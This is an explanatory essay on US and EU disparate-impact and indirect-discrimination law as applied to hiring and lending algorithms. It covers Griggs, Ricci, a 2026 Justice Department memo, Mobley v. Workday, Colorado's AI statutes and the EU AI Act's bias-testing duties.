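The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department memo that argues for narrowing disparate impact, recounts how the doctrine began. Duke Power, an electricity company, required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black workers more often than white workers. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971),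 reasoning that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

A disparate-impact case that reaches trial now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

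In 1989 the Supreme Court decided that, at the second step, an employer had only to offer some evidence of a business reason, and the worker had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in 1991 and put the burden of persuasion on the employer.

Suppose an employer selects people at the same rates as lending Rule 2 (60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B), and 80 of its 100 recruits do well. It could probably justify its method by showing that the method predicts good work. But a worker could point to Rule 1, which selects 56 per cent of A and 44 per cent of B, and also yields 100 recruits of whom 80 do well. The employer would then have to explain why it refuses a rule that works just as well with a smaller disparity.

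The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs according to race or sex. An employer therefore can't set a separate cut-off for each group, even if that is the only way to satisfy Rule 1. It would be safer to use new questions or a better model and apply them to everyone in the same way.

A disparate impact claim compares groups, but the right to bring it belongs to individuals. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80 per cent of white candidates. The state then promoted 23 per cent of the Black candidates and 14 per cent of the white ones, and argued that this final result was a defence to the discrimination claim. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the test had denied the Black candidates who failed it a chance at promotion, and promoting other Black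 candidates did not remedy this. An employer that satisfies demographic parity overall can therefore still lose a case about one stage of its selection process.

### The four-fifths rule

The law doesn't specify how large a disparity must be. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines' four-fifths rule generally treats a ratio of selection rates below 80 per cent as evidence of adverse impact. Lending comes under a different statute, but the lender's approval rates show how the rule works.

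| Rule | Group A approved | Group B approved | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 70% | 35% | 50% |
| Rule 1 | 56% | 44% | 79% |
| Rule 2 | 60% | 40% | 67% |
| Postcode model | 80% | 20% | 25% |

All four fail, but failing isn't illegal in itself because an employer can still justify its method. The rule is therefore much weaker than a legal requirement of demographic parity.

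Rule 1 fails so narrowly that a single decision would change the result. The lender could approve one more person in group B, which would raise the ratio to 45/56, or just over 80 per cent. It could also refuse one more person in group A, which would raise the ratio to 44/55, or exactly 80 per cent, without helping anyone in group B.

With only 100 people in each group, a gap as large as Rule 1's would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The guidelines account for chance by letting regulators disregard a larger gap if it is based on small numbers. Regulators can also act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant.

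The ratio can also hide large differences in refusal rates. A lender that approved 95 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another would pass with a ratio of 84 per cent, even though it refused the second group four times as often.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003 the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The Black pass rate was 54 per cent of the white rate and the Hispanic pass rate 34 per cent, both far below four fifths. None of the top scorers eligible for the vacancies was Black. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results.

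Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed the exams then sued the city for disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in their favor. The city had rejected the results because of the race of the people who did well, which it could do only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. Unequal pass rates weren't enough. The city would also have needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally good alternative with less disparity.

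The ruling resembles the complaint of the ten good borrowers in group A whom a lender with perfect foresight refuses to equalise approval rates. A correction for a group takes something from particular people, who can object as individuals that they lost it because of their race.

The Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. But New Haven couldn't change the rules after the candidates had studied and sat the exam. For an employer using software, this seems to favour choosing a better target or gathering better evidence during development over altering a ranking of real applicants.

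Retraining a model to reduce a racial gap is a harder case. Nobody has yet earned a place under the old model, but the developer's purpose is to change the racial balance of the results. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even race-neutral steps are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. That is hard to reconcile with what the Court said about designing tests, unless there is a sharp line between giving everyone a fair opportunity and wanting a less unequal result. A developer who picks the model with the smaller gap from two equally accurate ones is arguably doing both.

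### The federal case against disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

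In its memo of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The EEOC's chair had asked for its view on that question. The office also concluded that the EEOC's guidelines violate Title VII itself.

The memo's reasoning starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids the government to discriminate by race but doesn't promise equal results. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. If an employer can be liable for the difference alone, its safest course is to monitor the racial balance of its workforce and adjust it. The government would then be causing employers to discriminate by race, which it may not do directly. New Haven is the memo's main example. The Supreme Court gave the argument further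 support in a 2015 housing case, when it warned that disparate-impact liability without safeguards could lead to quotas.

The memo doesn't ask courts to strike the provisions down. It proposes reading them so that they catch only practices reflecting "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". This would change all three steps:

| Step | The EEOC's approach, as the memo describes it | The memo's approach |
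|---|---|---|
| Cause | The employer must analyse its own process to find what caused the disparity | The worker must prove that a specific practice caused it |
| Justification | The employer must usually validate the practice with a detailed study | Tests and qualifications count as job related unless they have no plausible connection to the job |
| Alternative | Not the focus of the memo's criticism | The worker must prove that an alternative works equally well, including on cost |

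The guidelines place a real burden on employers. By the memo's count, they list 34 "essential" items for documenting a study that shows a test predicts performance. A small firm would struggle to produce such a study, and might prefer to drop a useful test or quietly aim for a balanced workforce. The adjustment needed can be small, since under Rule 1 one extra refusal in group A is enough.

But the memo's reading is hard to reconcile with the history of the statute. The memo lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the practices it presumes to be job related, and Duke Power lost *Griggs* in 1971 because of such requirements. The Supreme Court decided that case on the basis that the company had no discriminatory intent. Presuming that a practice is job related also returns to the worker much of the burden of proof that Congress moved to the employer in 1991.

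The memo replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power. The company had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Reason's *DOJ Says Equal Opportunity Officials Pressured Employers Into Race-Based Discrimination* similarly argues that the early cases are best understood as intentional discrimination by proxy. That may well be true of Duke Power, but the Court gave a different reason, and the provision Congress wrote covers practices that cause a disparate impact, whether or not they reveal a motive.

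Software makes the disagreement more important. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can explain. In her view, the old question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires applies equally to résumé-scoring software. Looking for intent is of little use when nobody chose the proxies a model uses, as happened with the postcode model.

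The requirement of an equally good alternative would also be hard to meet if organisations could define their own goals freely. Suppose the same test applied to the hospitals that chose patients by predicted cost. A model that predicts illness is a better alternative if the goal is to help the ill, but a worse one if the goal is to manage spending. A court that deferred to a hospital's statement of its goal would never consider whether cost was the right thing to predict, which was the most important question in that case.

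### What has changed in practice

The memo doesn't bind courts. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, it binds only the EEOC and is neither a judicial finding nor a change in legislation. Workers can still sue under Title VII, and Crowell & Moring expects defendants to use the memo's arguments in those suits.

The EEOC has begun to withdraw its own rules. On 30 June it rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). It also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's timetable projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, though National Law Review noted that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Rescinding them would remove the EEOC's version of the four-fifths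 rule but would not change the statute.

Bloomberg Government reports that the memo complicates employers' decisions about whether to test their hiring tools for bias. An employer that tests and acts on the results risks a claim like the New Haven firefighters', while one that doesn't test may be unable to defend itself against a worker who brings her own statistics.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and since 1977 its main regulation, Regulation B, had referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test with effect from 21 July 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel also concluded, in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability*, that the act does not create such liability,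 because it reads the act's wording as concerned with the lender's state of mind and not with the results of its decisions.

The National Consumer Law Center objects that the bureau's position contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a judge could still side with the Center. Home loans are a partial exception, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. For most other loans, a refused borrower in group B can expect no help from federal regulators unless she has evidence that the lender meant to discriminate.

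Some states have promised to keep using disparate impact. In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states say that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite laws that Congress passed. They defend disparate impact partly as a way to "smoke out" disguised intentional discrimination, a purpose that the federal memo also accepts. But they think it should also cover unconscious prejudice and unnecessary barriers, regardless of intent. They can act on that view under their own civil rights laws without federal agreement.

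### Mobley v. Workday

Private lawsuits don't depend on the EEOC's support either. Derek Mobley filed the best-known one about hiring software in February 2023 against Workday, whose programs many large employers use to process job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time, and that the software's screening discriminates by race, age and disability. He says one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its products discriminate.

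In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, found Mobley's allegations of disparate impact plausible and let those claims proceed. She held that a software company can be liable as an employer's "agent" if the employer has delegated to it the task of rejecting or advancing candidates. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to exclude anyone.

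In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which allows other applicants aged 40 and over to join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. At these stages a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation and whether the applicants have enough in common.

The rulings show why the choice between intent and effect matters for software. An applicant can count his own rejections, but he can't see a developer's motives, and the developer may not have meant to discriminate. Even to prove a discriminatory effect, he will need data that only Workday and its customers hold, such as how the system ranked people of different ages for the same job. A hundred rejections could also reflect one candidate's qualifications or a crowded market.

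The federal memo doesn't directly threaten the age claim. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly leaves aside the separate age discrimination statute, because the Constitution treats age differently from race. But that statute gives employers an easier defence by letting them rely on a reasonable factor other than age.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's first law on algorithmic discrimination, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), was meant to make companies look for discrimination before anyone sued. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours an individual or a group because of a protected trait. The definition therefore covered intent and effect, for both individuals and groups.

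The law covered only "unlawful" unequal results, and it relied on existing discrimination law to decide which ones counted rather than picking a fairness criterion. Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises that the law added a duty for developers to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and that developers could earn a presumption that they had done so by following certain steps. A company that used such a system and discovered discrimination had to tell the state attorney general within 90 days, according to HR Dive.

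The Colorado law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague (CFO Dive). On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general had said he would not enforce the law that summer (Lowenstein Sandler).

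The federal government had objected on other grounds, using a version of the accurate bank's defence. A December 2025 executive order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's and warned that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

The warning has some merit, because a cautious developer might distort its predictions rather than risk an investigation. But the law didn't require equal scores. Under the usual three steps, a lender could defend an accurate score as necessary to its business. It could also reduce a disparity without distorting its predictions, by collecting better evidence about reliable borrowers or by lowering its threshold for approving loans.

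The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss. A definition that uses the word "unlawful" is only as clear as the law behind it, and that law was in dispute. A disparity also depends on who applies to a developer's customers and what cut-offs those customers set, which the developer doesn't control.

On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, and no longer uses the term. It also drops the old law's requirement that companies run risk programmes and carry out annual impact assessments, according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026).

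The new law concentrates on what an individual may learn and ask for. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, healthcare and public services. If the lender used such a system to refuse a borrower in Colorado, its obligations would run as follows:

- Before the decision, it must give notice that it uses the system.
- Within 30 days of refusing her, it must describe the decision and the system's part in it in plain language. A notice under federal credit law can serve instead if it covers the same ground.
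- If she asks, it must tell her how to correct inaccurate personal data.
- It must also offer a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision, look at the relevant evidence and not simply default to the system's output. Such a review comes closer to individualised justice than any similarity metric, because a borrower could explain a missed payment to someone able to act on it. However, she couldn't demand a new score, because the right of correction doesn't cover predictions, scores or opinions.

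None of these rights would reveal a gap in error rates, because a borrower learns only about her own case and the law doesn't require anyone to compare groups. Human review may also change less than lawmakers hope, since doctors at the American hospitals barely corrected the bias in their patients' risk scores. The law also excludes advertising, so it wouldn't cover a job advertisement that an algorithm shows mostly to men.

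Only the attorney general can enforce the new rules, and a company may get a chance to fix a violation first. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026) gave companies 60 days to do so. It also left existing discrimination law in place and set out how courts should divide fault between developers and the companies that use their systems. People in Colorado can therefore still bring claims about unequal effects under older laws, but they have to find the evidence themselves.

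### The European Union

European law draws a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive (2000), indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are "appropriate and necessary". The claimant doesn't have to prove intent. Once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove there was none.

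A merely convenient practice is harder to justify under the European test than it would be under the American memo. A bank could argue that avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim, but it would also have to show that its way of predicting them was necessary. Europe has no four-fifths rule, so courts decide case by case whether a disadvantage is large enough. Protection also varies by attribute, since the race directive covers goods and services as well as work, while the EU's general rules on age, disability and religion apply only to employment.

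Accuracy doesn't excuse direct discrimination in Europe either. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when reliable statistics supported the difference. Insurers had to end the practice in December 2012, even though young men have more car accidents than young women.

The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Their developers must examine training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The act doesn't specify a fairness criterion or a maximum gap, so developers still have to decide which disparities to measure. Examining the data could expose records made by prejudiced loan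 officers, but it wouldn't cover a threshold that a bank chooses later.

Looking for bias often requires information that privacy law restricts. A developer can't check approval rates by ethnic origin without knowing or estimating people's ethnic origin, which EU data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. The act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must also limit who has access, keep the data from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

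This goes against fairness through unawareness, but it doesn't let a bank use ethnic origin to decide who gets a loan.

The act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as credit scoring. It also proposed letting developers and users of other AI systems process sensitive data to look for bias, under similar conditions.
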